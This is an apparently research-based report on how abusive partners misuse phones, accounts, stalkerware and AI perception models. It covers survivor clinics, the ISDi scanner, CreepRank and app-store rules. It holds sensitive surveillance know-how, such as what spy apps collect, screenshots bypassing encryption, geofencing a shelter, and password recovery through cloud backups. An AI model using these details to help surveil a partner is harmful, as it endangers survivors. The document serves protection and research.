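# Misuse of Accessible Vision, Voice and Tracking Models for Partner Surveillance and Abuse

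## Partner abuse through technology, and the models that interpret faces, voices and places

Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of devices, accounts or software to monitor, control, harass or harm someone. A stranger or a colleague can commit it, but much of the research concerns current and former partners, such as a husband who reads his wife's messages or a man who tracks his former girlfriend's phone after she has moved out. Many researchers call the person targeted the survivor and the person responsible the abuser. Phones, shared accounts and cheap trackers gave abusers most of what they needed long before artificial intelligence was involved. Since about 2020, ordinary people have also been able to use models that recognise a face, work out where someone took a photograph, copy a voice or search hours of recordings. How much these models add to what abusers could already do is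 an open question.

Experts only partly agree on how to define technology-facilitated abuse. In *Defining and Conceptualizing Technology-Facilitated Abuse (“Tech Abuse”)*, Koukopoulos, Janickyj and Tanczer (2025) surveyed 316 academics, practitioners and policymakers using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and may revise their views after seeing the group's answers. Of those who answered, 92% agreed that the impact on the survivor should guide the definition, and 85% agreed that lack of consent should. Only 45% thought that technology-facilitated abuse was a distinct form of abuse. That doubt seems justified for abuse between partners, since the phone is usually one of several means of abuse.

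Those instruments often serve coercive control, a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation, threats and rules that takes away a person's freedom of action. Parliament made controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship a crime in England and Wales in 2015. The Office for National Statistics, which runs the main crime survey there, counts isolating people from support, depriving them of the means of escape and regulating their everyday lives as controlling behaviour (ONS, 2025). The pattern matters because single acts can look harmless. Many couples share their locations and know each other's PINs. Coercive control differs in what happens when one partner wants to stop, and software that handles one request at a time has no record of that.

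### How common it is

The most useful national figure comes from Australia, where Powell, Flynn and Hindes (2022), in *Technology-facilitated abuse*, surveyed 4,562 adults about 30 behaviours, from threatening messages to tracking software. They counted anyone who had ever experienced at least one of these as having experienced technology-facilitated abuse. That was 51% of respondents, and 34% had experienced monitoring or controlling behaviour, according to the researchers' summary in Monash Lens, *Half of Australians have experienced technology-facilitated abuse in their lifetimes*.

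The figure of half the country includes abuse by anyone, not only partners. When asked about their most recent experience, 36.7% of victims named a current or former partner as the abuser. That is 852 people, a little under a fifth of the whole sample. It is a minimum for partner abuse, because someone whose most recent abuser was a stranger may have been abused by a partner earlier. The sample is good but mixed. About three quarters of respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, in which 79% of those invited took part, and the rest came from an opt-in panel, in which 4% did. The survey came out in July 2022, before AI assistants that can interpret photographs reached the public.

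Other estimates range from 9% to 80%, mostly because some cover anyone who has been in a romantic relationship and others only people who have experienced partner violence. The estimates could therefore all be correct. Powell and colleagues cite an American survey in which 9% of people who had been in a romantic relationship reported psychological or emotional abuse by a partner online. They also cite three studies of survivors of partner violence, 60 to 63% of whom had experienced monitoring, harassment or cyberstalking through technology. *I really just leaned on my community for support* (Gupta, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) quotes reports that 63 to 80% of partner-violence cases involve technology.

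Prevalence figures also depend on how studies name and define the abuse. Koukopoulos and colleagues found 149 terms for the subject in the literature and 81 tools for measuring it, and two thirds of their experts could not name any of the tools. In one student study that Powell and colleagues describe, half the respondents had "stalked" an ex-partner on Facebook, but the figure is hard to interpret because the definition included looking through an ex's photos for pictures of the ex's new partner.

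Estimates of domestic abuse depend on how many abusive behaviours a person must report to count as a victim. *Evaluating a new measure of domestic abuse* (ONS, 2025) applied several definitions to the same survey answers. It counted 26.1% of people as victims since the age of 16 when one abusive behaviour was enough, and 19.6% when two were required. For the past year alone, the figure fell from 8.0% to 5.0%. The survey covers domestic abuse of every kind and gives no separate figure for technology, but the choice of definition also affects estimates of abuse through technology. BriefTea's news digest *Domestic abuse hit 4.7 million adults in England and Wales* (2026) reports a rise from 7.8% to 9.6% in the year to March 2026, mostly from abuse by former partners. It also reports a warning from ONS that changes to the survey may have affected the size of the increase.

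These surveys miss coercive control almost entirely. ONS concluded that a short self-completed questionnaire cannot gather enough information to establish whether the offence took place. Women's Aid, a British charity, objects that publishing prevalence without impact understates the difference between men and women. The Australian results support this objection, showing differences in fear and repeated abuse that a yes-or-no count of incidents would mostly miss. ANROWS's *Technology-facilitated abuse* (2022), a fact sheet from the institute that published the survey, reports that 26% of women felt afraid because of the abuse, compared with 13% of men. Repeated abuse by the same person affected 31% of women and 19% of men.

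### The intimate adversary

Engineers design security around a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker. The usual model assumes a remote stranger who doesn't have the phone, the password or personal knowledge of the owner. An intimate adversary is an attacker who knows the target personally and may share her home, devices, passwords, accounts or children. Defences based on the usual assumptions fail against him. A password doesn't show who typed it, encryption protects against eavesdroppers but not against someone who has logged in, and security questions rely on facts a spouse knows.

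Abuse through technology is worse when the abuser owns the victim's device or account. In *A Stalker's Paradise*, by Freed, Palmer and colleagues, one survivor explained that her husband had bought her phone in his own name, and the phone company would not let her change the account. The company was following a sensible rule against fraud, but in this case the rule left her husband in control of the account.

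That study, from 2018, remains a good map of the problem. The researchers held focus groups with 39 survivors in New York City and interviewed 50 professionals who worked with survivors, among them social workers, lawyers and police officers. They describe a "UI-bound adversary", meaning someone who has got past the login and from then on uses only the ordinary screens and menus, the user interface. He needs no technical skill. Freed and colleagues sorted the attacks they heard about into four classes:

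| Class of attack | How the abuser gets in | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the device or account | Buys the phone, holds the family plan, gives a child a device | Tracks location, reads backups, cuts off service, takes or destroys the phone |
| Compromise of the device or account | Forces or guesses a password, looks through an unlocked phone | Reads messages, installs monitoring software, deletes evidence, impersonates the survivor |
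| Harmful messages or posts | Needs no access | Threatens and harasses her, her friends and her family |
| Exposure of private information | Uses what he already knows or has copied | Publishes intimate images, health details or her address, or threatens to |

The methods participants described were fairly mundane. Twenty-eight participants described survivors who had shared passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was still good. Twenty-six spoke of hacked accounts, which typically meant that the abuser had guessed the password or answered the reset questions. Participants mentioned location tracking 47 times, describing abusers who used services meant for finding a lost phone or keeping an eye on family. Many people worried about stalkerware, software made or sold to monitor another person's device in secret, but participants knew of only three cases in which anyone had confirmed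 spyware on a phone. More often the abuser had used a dual-use app, one with a legitimate purpose such as supervising a child.

Intimate knowledge helps even an abuser who has no access. An attorney described threats posted in a private code that the survivor understood at once but an outsider would read as innocent. A social network's moderators are unlikely to recognize such threats.

These counts show how many participants, including both survivors and professionals, raised each subject, so they are weak evidence of how common each attack is. All the survivors were women, and all but one had stopped living with the abuser. The study explains well how the attacks work and why the obvious remedy can be dangerous. If a survivor removes monitoring software or changes her password, the abuser loses access and will probably notice, which Freed and colleagues warn can set off worse violence.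 They propose that designers review new features from an abuser's point of view before release and look for ways to distinguish the abuser's use of an account from the survivor's.

Access also changes over the course of a relationship. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' experience into physical control, escape and life apart. An abuser who lives with the survivor can pick up her phone. Once she has a new phone, new accounts and an address he doesn't know, much of the first two rows of the table no longer applies, unless a shared child carries a device between the homes. He still has his memory of her, and usually many photographs of her and recordings of her voice.

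### Embeddings and thresholds

A perception model is a trained model that turns images, sound or sensor signals into information, such as who is present, where someone took a photo or what a person said. It makes a photograph far more useful to an abuser. In face recognition, for example, software crops the face from a picture, and a neural network converts the crop into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, none of which stands for a single feature such as the nose or the eyes. Developers train the network so that two pictures of the same person produce lists that are close together and pictures of different people produce lists that are far apart, even when lighting, age and haircut vary. Speaker recognition works in much the same way, using a few seconds of speech instead of a photo.

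A common way to compare two embeddings, *u* and *v*, is to take the cosine of the angle between them:

*s* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The score *s* is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold, *t*, and the software reports a match when *s* is at least *t*. The software can falsely match two different people or miss a match between two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. No threshold eliminates both errors as long as some lookalikes score higher than some blurred pictures of the right person.

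The size of the search matters just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a threshold lets through one false match per 100,000 comparisons between different people. A phone that checks a single face at the lock screen will very rarely open for the wrong person. A search of 10 million pictures of strangers at the same threshold has an expected 100 false matches (10,000,000 ÷ 100,000). Tightening the threshold to one in 10 million reduces that to about one, but the search then misses more genuine pictures, especially where the person is half turned away or badly lit.

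The intimate adversary has an advantage here too, because he knows the face he is looking for and can discard the strangers from a hundred results himself. A loose match threshold finds more pictures of her and adds a few minutes of sorting. But he has no way to check a match when he wants to identify somebody he has never met, such as a man standing next to her in a picture. A false match may then send him after a person with no connection to either of them.

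Some perception models don't compare embeddings against a threshold. A model may work out where a photograph was taken from road signs, plants and building styles, and a speech model may just transcribe the words. These models can also be wrong, and a wrong answer that sounds confident can be dangerous if a jealous man believes it.

### Three ways to get a model

Who could stop this misuse depends on where the model runs. With a hosted service, the user sends a photo or recording to a company's computers and gets back an answer. Because the company handles every request, it can choose whether to refuse some requests, ask for proof of consent, keep records for the police or close accounts.

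The manufacturer of a consumer device, such as a phone, a doorbell camera or a pair of glasses, decides which functions to include, whether a light or an alert warns other people, and what the next software update changes. If the model runs on the device, the manufacturer may never learn what an individual customer does with it. The customer who controls the settings may also be the abuser, as in the case of the husband whom the phone company listened to.

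Anybody can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer's supervision, so the developer can't refuse requests or close a user's account. In a paper for UN Women, *How AI is Exacerbating Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls*, Cerise, Lentz and colleagues (2025) point out that openness lets outsiders scrutinise a model but also lets others adapt it for harm. Other parties can still act, such as a court or the social network that holds the photographs. If somebody builds a downloaded model into a phone app, the app store can also act, even though the model's developer can't.

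### What would count as something new

Cerise and colleagues also argue that AI can link scattered pieces of data into a profile of a woman who has tried to stay anonymous after leaving an abusive partner. The claim is plausible and worth worrying about, but they don't measure how often this happens. Demonstrating that a model can find someone wouldn't show that either. The abusers in New York already knew where their partners were because they had the password or paid the bill. A model that guesses location from a photo would be less useful to them than the access they already had.

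Judging whether these models give abusers anything new requires comparing them with what abusers could already do, such as using shared passwords. A model could extend an abuser's reach after he has lost access and has only a face or a voice to work from. While he still has access, it could save him labour by searching months of recordings that he would never have sat through. Either would be a real change, and evidence of it should appear in court cases, clinic records or survivors' accounts.

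## 2018 to 2026: What clinics found on survivors' devices and accounts

Interviews record what survivors and the people helping them believe an abuser did. Since 2018, technologists at a few clinics have also examined survivors' phones and accounts for signs of how he did it. Before that, when a survivor said her phone was acting strangely, social workers and lawyers had little information about the cause. They tended to assume the phone had spyware and that she should reset it or throw it away. Commercial repair services often failed to find the cause, and their staff had no training in what an abuser might do next.

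*Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (Havron, Freed and colleagues, 2019) proposed treating the problem roughly as a doctor would, with a private appointment, a standard examination and advice. This work led to New York's Clinic to End Tech Abuse, which opened in October 2018 in partnership with the mayor's office that runs the city's Family Justice Centers, according to *A Digital Safety Dilemma* (Tseng, Freed and colleagues, 2021). The New York team drew on a similar clinic that already existed in Seattle by 2019, staffed by volunteers from the technology industry. A third clinic works from the University of Wisconsin in Madison. All three are small, with 25 consultants in New York and four at each of the others in spring 2023, according to *Navigating Traumatic Stress Reactions During Computer Security Interventions* (Ramjit, Dolci and colleagues, 2024).

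### A consultation, step by step

A social worker, lawyer or case manager who knows the survivor's history refers her to the clinic. All later messages go through that person, so the technologists never need her name, and she has someone to plan with afterwards. In the original trial, sessions took place in a private room at a Family Justice Center and lasted half an hour to two hours. One researcher talked with the survivor while another handled the devices.

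Consultants begin by asking the survivor what worries her. The answers are often vague. Freed, Havron and colleagues (2019), in *Is my phone hacked?*, analysed notes and recordings from 31 survivors in the same trial, 15 of whom described something suspicious, such as static, beeps or echoes during calls. Consultants then use a questionnaire to cover things she may not have thought of, such as whether the abuser could guess her passwords, who pays for her phone, and whether the children take their devices when they visit him. They treat it as a checklist and let the survivor lead the conversation. The researchers added five questions about children's devices after showing drafts to 56 professionals in 14 focus groups.

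Next they draw a map of the people, devices and accounts in the survivor's life and the connections between them. They call it a technograph, after the family diagrams that doctors and therapists use. It helps because the abuser often gets access through a device or account that isn't hers. One abuser had full access to a survivor's cloud account through her child's tablet. The consultants recommended a new account, but she refused because she would have lost hundreds of dollars' worth of music.

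With her permission, the consultants then scan her phones and tablets for suspicious apps. They also sit beside her and go through the security pages of her email, cloud and social media accounts, which list the devices that have signed in. This part is hard to automate because only she can recognize a laptop on the list as her former husband's. None of the 31 survivors had known these pages existed. The consultants also check location sharing, backups and the fingerprints that can unlock a device.

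The last step is safety planning, which should come before anyone changes a setting. Cutting off an abuser's access can lead to worse violence, as the interviews in *A Stalker's Paradise* had suggested. He may realize that the survivor has discovered him, and he may try to regain in person the control he has lost. The survivor and her case worker therefore consider what he would notice, what information he would lose and what he would probably do in response. A paralegal told Havron and colleagues that in some cases "it would be advantageous to leave the spyware on", and that in others it should be removed immediately. Guo, Yang and colleagues, in *How Experts Personalize Privacy & Security Advice for At-Risk Users* (2026), still use deleting an abuser's spyware as their example of reasonable advice that could lead to physical violence.

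The warning rests on professionals' experience, and neither New York study measured how often violence follows. The centres' leaders had not told Havron and colleagues of any survivor who suffered retaliation because of a consultation, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than a follow-up study would provide. Leaving everything in place also has drawbacks. One survivor told the consultants that she would change her passwords that day, let her abuser get angry and call the police if he did anything, and they respected her decision.

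### How the scanner works

The New York team wrote its own scanning program, ISDi (IPV Spyware Discovery, where IPV means intimate partner violence). Ordinary antivirus apps ignored dual-use apps, and installing an antivirus app could alert an abuser because some spyware reports every new app on the phone. ISDi runs on the consultant's laptop and reads the phone's list of installed apps through a USB cable, including apps that don't appear on the screen. It doesn't open messages or photos. The team tested it against six capable spyware products and found that five gave the abuser no way to infer a scan. The sixth could show him that somebody had connected a cable, but not why.

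ISDi gives each app a threat score by adding up the weights of whichever signs apply:

- 1.0 if the app is on a list of known spyware
- 0.8 if it is on a list of dual-use apps
- 0.8 if it came from outside the official app store
- 0.3 if its name contains a word such as "spy" or "track"
- −0.1 if the phone's maker or network installed it

A dual-use app from outside the store would score 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and appear near the top of the consultant's screen. A phone-finding app that came with the phone would score 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Havron and colleagues concede that the weights are somewhat arbitrary, but the weights mattered little in practice because no device had more than five flagged apps. The lists included over 500 iPhone apps and 5,000 Android apps. The team deliberately left doubtful entries on them because a consultant can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, while a missed app could leave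 a survivor under surveillance.

The program also checks whether somebody has removed a device's built-in restrictions, since removing them makes it possible to install more powerful spyware. It found one such device, a tablet that an abuser had bought for his partner and insisted she use for her accounts. She was living in a shelter by then and brought the tablet to the consultation wrapped in tinfoil. She decided to stop using it.

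### 44 survivors and 105 devices

Over six months the team saw 44 survivors, 43 women and one man, who brought 105 devices between them. The consultants scanned 75 phones and tablets and checked 97 devices by hand. Twenty survivors believed that the abuser had broken into their accounts or knew things he could only have learned there. The consultants found security problems for 23 of the 44, or 52%:

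| What the consultants found | Survivors | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A password the abuser knew or could probably guess | 14 | He could have got in, but not that he did |
| An unknown device, or the abuser's, signed in to or trusted by an account | 12 | Probable access by someone else |
| A phone plan the abuser shared or paid for | 4 | Possible access to location and call records |
| Possible spyware | 3 | A suspicious program she had not knowingly installed |
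| A device without its built-in restrictions | 1 | A greater risk of hidden software |

Some survivors had more than one problem.

The scanner contributed little to these findings. It flagged 79 apps, none of which was openly sold for spying. Eighteen were false positives unrelated to abuse. The other 61 were dual-use apps, mostly for finding a phone or supervising a child, and the survivors recognised all but one of them. The exception could turn a phone into a remote surveillance camera with motion detection, and it was bought while the survivor was living with her abuser. The other two cases of possible spyware appear to be browser extensions that the consultants found by looking through laptops.

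The consultants also checked the settings by hand, because a survivor may know that she has a map app without knowing that it sends her location to her former partner.

The consultants found nothing wrong for 19 survivors, many of whom left visibly relieved. Two others had problems that neither the team nor outside experts could explain. One survivor pointed out that finding nothing didn't make her experience any less real.

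Havron and colleagues caution that in most cases they had no proof that the weakness they found caused the survivor's trouble. The sample was small, came from one city and consisted of people already worried about technology, so 52% is not an estimate for survivors in general. Most important, all but one of the 44 had stopped living with the abuser. Almost all had also changed or reset their devices since leaving, which usually removes spyware, and many of the abusers could no longer get to the devices to reinstall it. The low spyware count is therefore very weak evidence about women who still live with an abuser.

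The recordings that Freed and colleagues analysed show more clearly how an abuser keeps getting back in. In a pattern shared by several survivors, a woman often changes her passwords and chooses strong ones, yet her abuser still knows what is in her accounts, so she concludes that her phone has spyware. A scan finds none. But she saves each new password in a note or photo, which her phone copies to a cloud account he may be able to open, so he could get the new passwords each time she changes them.

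### Consultations by phone

By March 2020 the New York clinic had seen 144 survivors in person. Then the pandemic closed the Family Justice Centers, and within about two weeks the clinic had moved consultations to audio-only conference calls. A survivor now had to ask for help on a phone that her abuser might be monitoring, possibly with him in the next room. The clinic began asking beforehand whether she had a safe place to talk and a safe device, one the abuser had never physically handled.

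Tseng and colleagues, who volunteered at the clinic, studied 24 of these calls and held focus groups with seven consultants. They found that the safety questions rarely stopped a consultation. Some survivors switched to another device, such as a work laptop, while others chose to go ahead without being sure that theirs was safe. One consultant thought the questions were an improvement, because survivors had often brought compromised phones to in-person sessions without anyone asking in advance. Other consultants missed having a case worker down the hall.

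Consultants also couldn't scan devices during the calls, because scanning required a cable. Instead, they talked survivors through their settings one screen at a time and often had to finish by email. The New York clinic was still working by audio call in 2023, so its later caseload can't show whether spyware has become more common since the first trial.

Consultants also struggled with cases in which they found nothing. Ramjit and colleagues interviewed 11 consultants across the three clinics and heard about survivors who returned months after such a consultation with the same fears. The consultants wanted to take these survivors seriously, since police and courts often hadn't, but worried about confirming a belief that might be false. Experts expect the most advanced spyware, of the kind governments buy, to be rare in partner abuse. But the clinics mostly lack the tools to rule it out in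 a particular case, so consultants can only tell a survivor that it is unlikely.

### Proving covert monitoring in court

One survivor in the New York trial had a court order against her abuser and was getting harassing messages from a series of unfamiliar numbers. She said the police didn't want to file a report because she couldn't prove that he was the sender. A survivor needs evidence both that she is being monitored or harassed and that her abuser is responsible.

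Stephenson, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Evidence of Technology-Facilitated Abuse in Wisconsin*, asked 19 advocates, lawyers, police and others who help survivors how useful such evidence is in legal cases. Harassment usually leaves messages that a survivor can photograph or screenshot, but covert monitoring often leaves her with nothing to save. The best evidence of monitoring is a detailed account log showing that the abuser opened her private data, if the company keeps one and she can get it. Otherwise she may bring a spying device she has found, or a screenshot showing that he was able to watch her. Some survivors have only circumstantial evidence, such as the abuser turning up in places they had told nobody about.

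How much circumstantial evidence helps a survivor depends on the case. For a restraining order or a divorce in Wisconsin, a judge asks whether her account is more likely than not to be true. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In either case, the abuser can dispute that a screenshot is genuine or produce forged evidence. The judge may also accept every fact but decide that the conduct doesn't fit the law. Wisconsin's legal definition of domestic abuse covers only physical and sexual violence, so survivors have to rely on harassment and stalking laws, which lawmakers didn't write with shared cloud accounts in mind.

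Collecting evidence can conflict with staying safe. A survivor who deletes a monitoring app may destroy her best proof, so the New York consultants suggested photographing it first. But recording evidence can also alert the abuser. One woman found a login on her cloud account that she believed was her abuser's and immediately took a screenshot, which her phone would have copied to the same account, where he could see it. The consultants had her delete the screenshot.

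Consultants might be able to produce a better record during the consultation itself, since they are already looking at the relevant screens. Stephenson, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Trauma-Informed Digital Evidence Collection*, built Sherloc, a tool that documents what a consultant finds and produces a report for court. They showed a prototype to legal professionals, surveyed 12 judges and tried the tool in three consultations in Madison. Survivors and advocates responded well, but three consultations are too few to show how well such reports would withstand a challenge from an abuser's lawyer.

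### Newer caseloads

The clinics are too few to track national trends. Stephenson and colleagues knew of only four in 2026, three in the United States and one in British Columbia. Large charities see more people but publish less detail. The British domestic abuse charity Refuge (2025) reported that referrals to its specialist team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse were 62% higher in the first nine months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

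The 62% rise is a large increase in demand for one team's help, but it doesn't show how much abuse rose, or whether it rose at all. Referrals also go up when more social workers learn that a team exists, when other services close or when survivors become more willing to report. The team's work includes economic abuse, and Refuge gives no separate figure for technology. It also gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 50 referrals to 81 or from 5,000 to 8,100. Refuge adds that the team had received more referrals by the end of September than in all of 2024, but a 62% rise would produce roughly that result. If referrals had arrived evenly through 2024, nine months at the higher rate would come to 1.62 × 0.75, or about 1.2 times the 2024 total.

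Refuge says survivors now raise concerns about hidden cameras and microphones in most of its team's cases. A concern doesn't prove that a device is present, but some survivors do find devices. One woman, whom Refuge calls Lynda, found a tiny camera on the soundbar and another inside a light switch while cleaning her house. The New York consultants examined the devices that survivors brought to them and didn't search their homes, so their results can't show how common hidden cameras were in 2019.

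Refuge also mentions deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings that look or sound real) but doesn't say how many survivors reported them. Neither its figures nor the New York trial's list of problems has a category for AI. A clinic that tried to count such cases would miss many of them. For example, if an abuser uploads a survivor's photograph to a face-recognition website, the search runs on his computer and the company's and leaves no trace on her phone. A consultant could at most notice that the abuser knows something he shouldn't.

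### Is simple access enough?

Havron and colleagues suggest that spyware was rare in their trial partly because many abusers could already watch survivors through compromised accounts. If that is right, a better surveillance tool would add little for an abuser who already knows the password. This explanation is consistent with the experts' view that advanced spyware is rare in partner abuse, and with the methods survivors described in *A Stalker's Paradise*.

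The clinic's figures support this less strongly than they seem to. The fairer comparison is between the 12 survivors who had an unknown device, or the abuser's, connected to an account and the three who had possible spyware. The 14 with weak passwords are a poorer measure, because a guessable password only gives an abuser the opportunity to get in. The group of 12 is still four times as large as the spyware group, but the comparison is biased towards account access because a login can outlast a change of phone and spyware usually can't.

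The argument is weakest for couples who still live together. An abuser who can pick up his partner's phone can read it, but he can also install software on it or put a camera in the light switch. Access makes these more elaborate tools easier to use too, and he may want them, as Lynda's abuser apparently did, to learn what the phone doesn't show, such as who comes to the house while he is out. Only one participant in the New York trial still lived with her abuser, so the trial provides almost no evidence of how many other abusers do the same.

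Moving out often doesn't end the abuser's access. Nearly all of the survivors in the trial had left, but more than a quarter of them still had an account connected to the abuser's device or an unknown one. Four were still on a phone plan the abuser shared or paid for. One mother tried to get rid of the phone her former partner had given their child, but a court ruled that the child was entitled to keep it. Twelve of the 31 survivors in the recordings study said their abusers also reached them through other people, including children, friends and coworkers.

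The clinics try to cut off abusers' access to survivors' devices and accounts, and some abusers do lose all of it. Freed and colleagues expected that as survivors secured their accounts, abusers might turn to more sophisticated spyware. That seems most likely where an abuser can still get hold of a device, for example when a child carries a tablet between two homes. Without a device in hand, he will usually find spyware difficult to install, and is left with what he already has, such as an old photograph of the survivor.

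## 2018 to 2026: Spy apps, app-store bans and phone scanners

An abuser who can get his partner's phone for a few minutes can install an app that copies her messages, calls and location to a website where he can see them. The clinics found few of these apps, but nearly all the survivors they saw had already moved out. Companies sell the apps openly on the web. Google and Apple ban most of them from their stores, and security firms make scanners that look for them.

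### What the apps collect

*Thwart Me If You Can* (Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) gives the most detailed picture, based on 8,421 Android files. The Coalition Against Stalkerware, a group of security companies, survivor networks and digital-rights organisations, had identified them as stalkerware by the end of 2022. For each function, the researchers searched the code for the permission an app would need and the commands that would carry it out. They also ran many of the apps on simulated phones to check their results.

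| What the app can collect or record | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Location | 91% |
| Text messages | 70% |
| Call history | 54% |
| Regular screenshots | 43% |
| Calendar entries | 42% |
| Photos taken with the phone's camera | 35% |
| Phone calls | 29% |
| Typing or notifications | 7% |

Screenshots get around a messaging app's encryption because the phone has to display a message for its owner to read it. About 12% of the files could also alert the abuser when the phone entered or left an area he had marked on a map. Jadhav and colleagues point out that he could mark an area around a shelter.

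The percentages are based on the apps' code, which doesn't show which functions buyers use. They also count every file, and the 8,421 files came from 3,143 distinct apps, so an app with 40 versions counts 40 times.

### Why dual-use apps are hard to ban

App stores can easily reject an app advertised for catching a cheating wife. An app for finding a lost phone or following a child home from school is harder to judge, because it works the same way when a husband uses it to track his wife. Analysing the code therefore doesn't help much, and researchers looking for dual-use apps in bulk have to rely on developers' descriptions.

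For *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), Chatterjee and colleagues searched Google Play as an abuser might, using phrases such as "track wife's location", and then searched again with the store's suggestions. A classifier trained on app descriptions helped them sort the results. Searches in English with the store set to the United States turned up 2,473 dual-use apps, which the security tools of the time didn't flag.

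Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues (2022), in *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, extended the search to 15 languages and 27 countries, collecting 51,868 apps over 47 days in 2020. After checking 350 apps per language by hand, they labelled 854 different apps as dual-use and estimated that the whole collection contained 3,988, or about 8%. English searches alone would have missed 28% of the labelled apps, which matters for the clinics' scanner, ISDi, because it originally relied on lists of apps found through English searches.

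Google Play's search box blocked 80% of the English queries that openly mentioned spying on a partner, but none of those in six of the other languages. In Spanish, it even suggested a search for tracking one's husband.

The number of dual-use apps in the store seems to have fallen. The American searches in English found 563 of the labelled apps, far fewer than in 2018, and Google Play had removed 83% of the apps on the 2018 list. Earlier enforcement by Google is a likelier cause than its policy against stalkerware, which Almansoori and colleagues think may be part of the reason. They date that policy to August 2020, but they finished collecting apps on 13 June 2020, so it can't explain why they found fewer. The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because the 563 includes only apps that somebody had labelled by hand.

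### CreepRank and guilt by association

Descriptions are a poor guide when developers write them to get past a store's reviewers. *The Many Kinds of Creepware Used for Interpersonal Attacks* (2020), by Roundy, Barmaimon Mendelberg and colleagues, instead used the other apps on the same phone as a clue. The security company Norton, where two of the researchers worked, supplied anonymised lists of the apps on tens of millions of its customers' Android phones. The researchers' algorithm, CreepRank, starts from a few known spy apps and looks for others that repeatedly appear on the same phones.

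In a made-up example with six phones, an icon hider conceals other apps, and a message bomber floods a phone number with texts.

| Phone | Apps installed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Known spy app, icon hider |
| 2 | Known spy app, icon hider, weather app |
| 3 | Icon hider, message bomber |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Weather app |

The known spy app starts with a score of 1 and the others with 0. Each phone then takes the highest score of any app on it, so phones 1 and 2 get 1 and the rest get 0. Next, each app takes the average score of the phones it is on:

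- icon hider: (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67
- weather app: (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.25
- message bomber: 0

In the second round, phone 3 gets 0.67 because it has the icon hider, and phones 4 to 6 get 0.25 because they have the weather app. The message bomber's average rises to 0.67 and the weather app's to (1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.44. The bomber now ranks above the weather app, although it has never been on the same phone as the spy app. CreepRank rescales the scores after each round so that they don't keep rising, and repeats the process until the ranking stops changing.

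The bomber's high score rests on a single phone, however, and with millions of apps some rare ones will share a phone with spyware by chance. CreepRank therefore assumes that an app is innocent until there is a lot of evidence against it. If *n* phones have the app and *k* of them count as suspicious, the final score is:

score = (*k* + 0.09) / (*n* + 185.09)

Roundy and colleagues derived the two constants from how rarely apps in the data appeared alongside known spyware. An app on two phones, both suspicious, scores 2.09 ÷ 187.09, or about 0.01. An app on 2,000 phones, of which 1,000 are suspicious, scores about 0.46. The correction cut the number of irrelevant apps in the top 1,000 from 857 to 143, counting an app as irrelevant if it had nothing to do with attacks on other people or protection from them.

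The researchers started with 18 known spy apps and data for 2017, then reviewed the top 1,000 apps by hand. They counted 372 apps for surveillance, 115 for faking messages, calls or identities, 80 for harassment and 42 for defending people. Some of the harassment apps were pranks that only pretended to track a phone. In a review of one, a woman wrote that she had called the police because it showed her abusive ex a block away.

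CreepRank can also suggest how people use dual-use apps. One popular app was marketed for child safety but tended to appear on the same phones as "Boyfriend Tracker Free" and "Cheating Spouse". That is good circumstantial evidence that some people used it on partners. But Norton's data didn't include who owned a phone or what anyone did with the apps on it.

Roundy and colleagues reported 1,095 apps to Google, which judged that 813 (74%) broke its rules and removed them. This suggests that the ranking was useful and that Google's own review had missed many violations. New apps soon replaced those removed. When the researchers repeated the ranking with data from 2018 and 2019, only 110 apps from the first top 1,000 appeared in the second, although they had changed the starting list, which may account for some of the turnover.

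### What Google and Apple allow

As of May 2026, the stalkerware section of Google's *Malware* policy allows monitoring apps on Google Play only if developers design and market them exclusively for parents monitoring children or employers monitoring workers. An approved app must show a permanent notification and a recognisable icon. Its store page must disclose the monitoring and can't link to a version elsewhere that breaks the rules. Nobody may use such an app to track any other adult, such as a spouse, even with that person's permission.

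*Stalkerware won't disappear with a notification*, by the campaigning charity Privacy International, quotes the rule's looser 2020 wording, which allowed an app to track a spouse without permission as long as a notification stayed on the screen. The new version is better, since a woman under coercive control may agree to monitoring because she is afraid to refuse. But it is hard to enforce, because Google can inspect an app's code and description but can't tell whether the phone's user is a daughter or a wife. Privacy International argues that the approved apps don't differ technically from stalkerware. That seems right for most monitoring functions, and the difference is whether the person carrying the phone can see the app.

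Google requires developers to label monitoring apps in their code. Google's *Use of the isMonitoringTool Flag* explains that Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner, then notifies the phone's user that such an app is present. This helps a survivor who didn't know about the app, but it does much less for someone whose partner insists on the app, checks that it is still there and would take her phone away if she removed it.

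Apple's *App Review Guidelines* ban hidden or undocumented features in iPhone apps, as well as fake location trackers, even those presented as jokes. Apple made its own exception for families in 2019, when it let parental-control apps use mobile device management, a technology employers use to control work phones. iClarified's *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines* (2019) reports that Apple set strict privacy limits on this use, and that the change followed accusations that Apple was removing rivals to its own screen-time feature. Developers in the European Union and Japan can now distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's store, but the ban on hidden features still applies to those apps.

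### Selling outside the store

Android has long let people install apps from websites, which is called sideloading. Sellers who distribute apps this way don't need Google's approval and pay no store fees. In *Surveillance Disguised as Protection*, Maier, Tanczer and Klausner (2025) compared 20 sideloaded apps sold as parental controls with 20 from Google Play. They found the sideloaded apps by searching the web as a worried parent might, then installed them and examined their code, functions and network traffic.

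| | 20 sideloaded apps | 20 apps from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of permissions that Android classes as dangerous | 21 | 11.8 |
| Apps disguised under another name | 17 | 0 |
| Apps with no feature specific to parenting, such as time limits | 5 | 0 |
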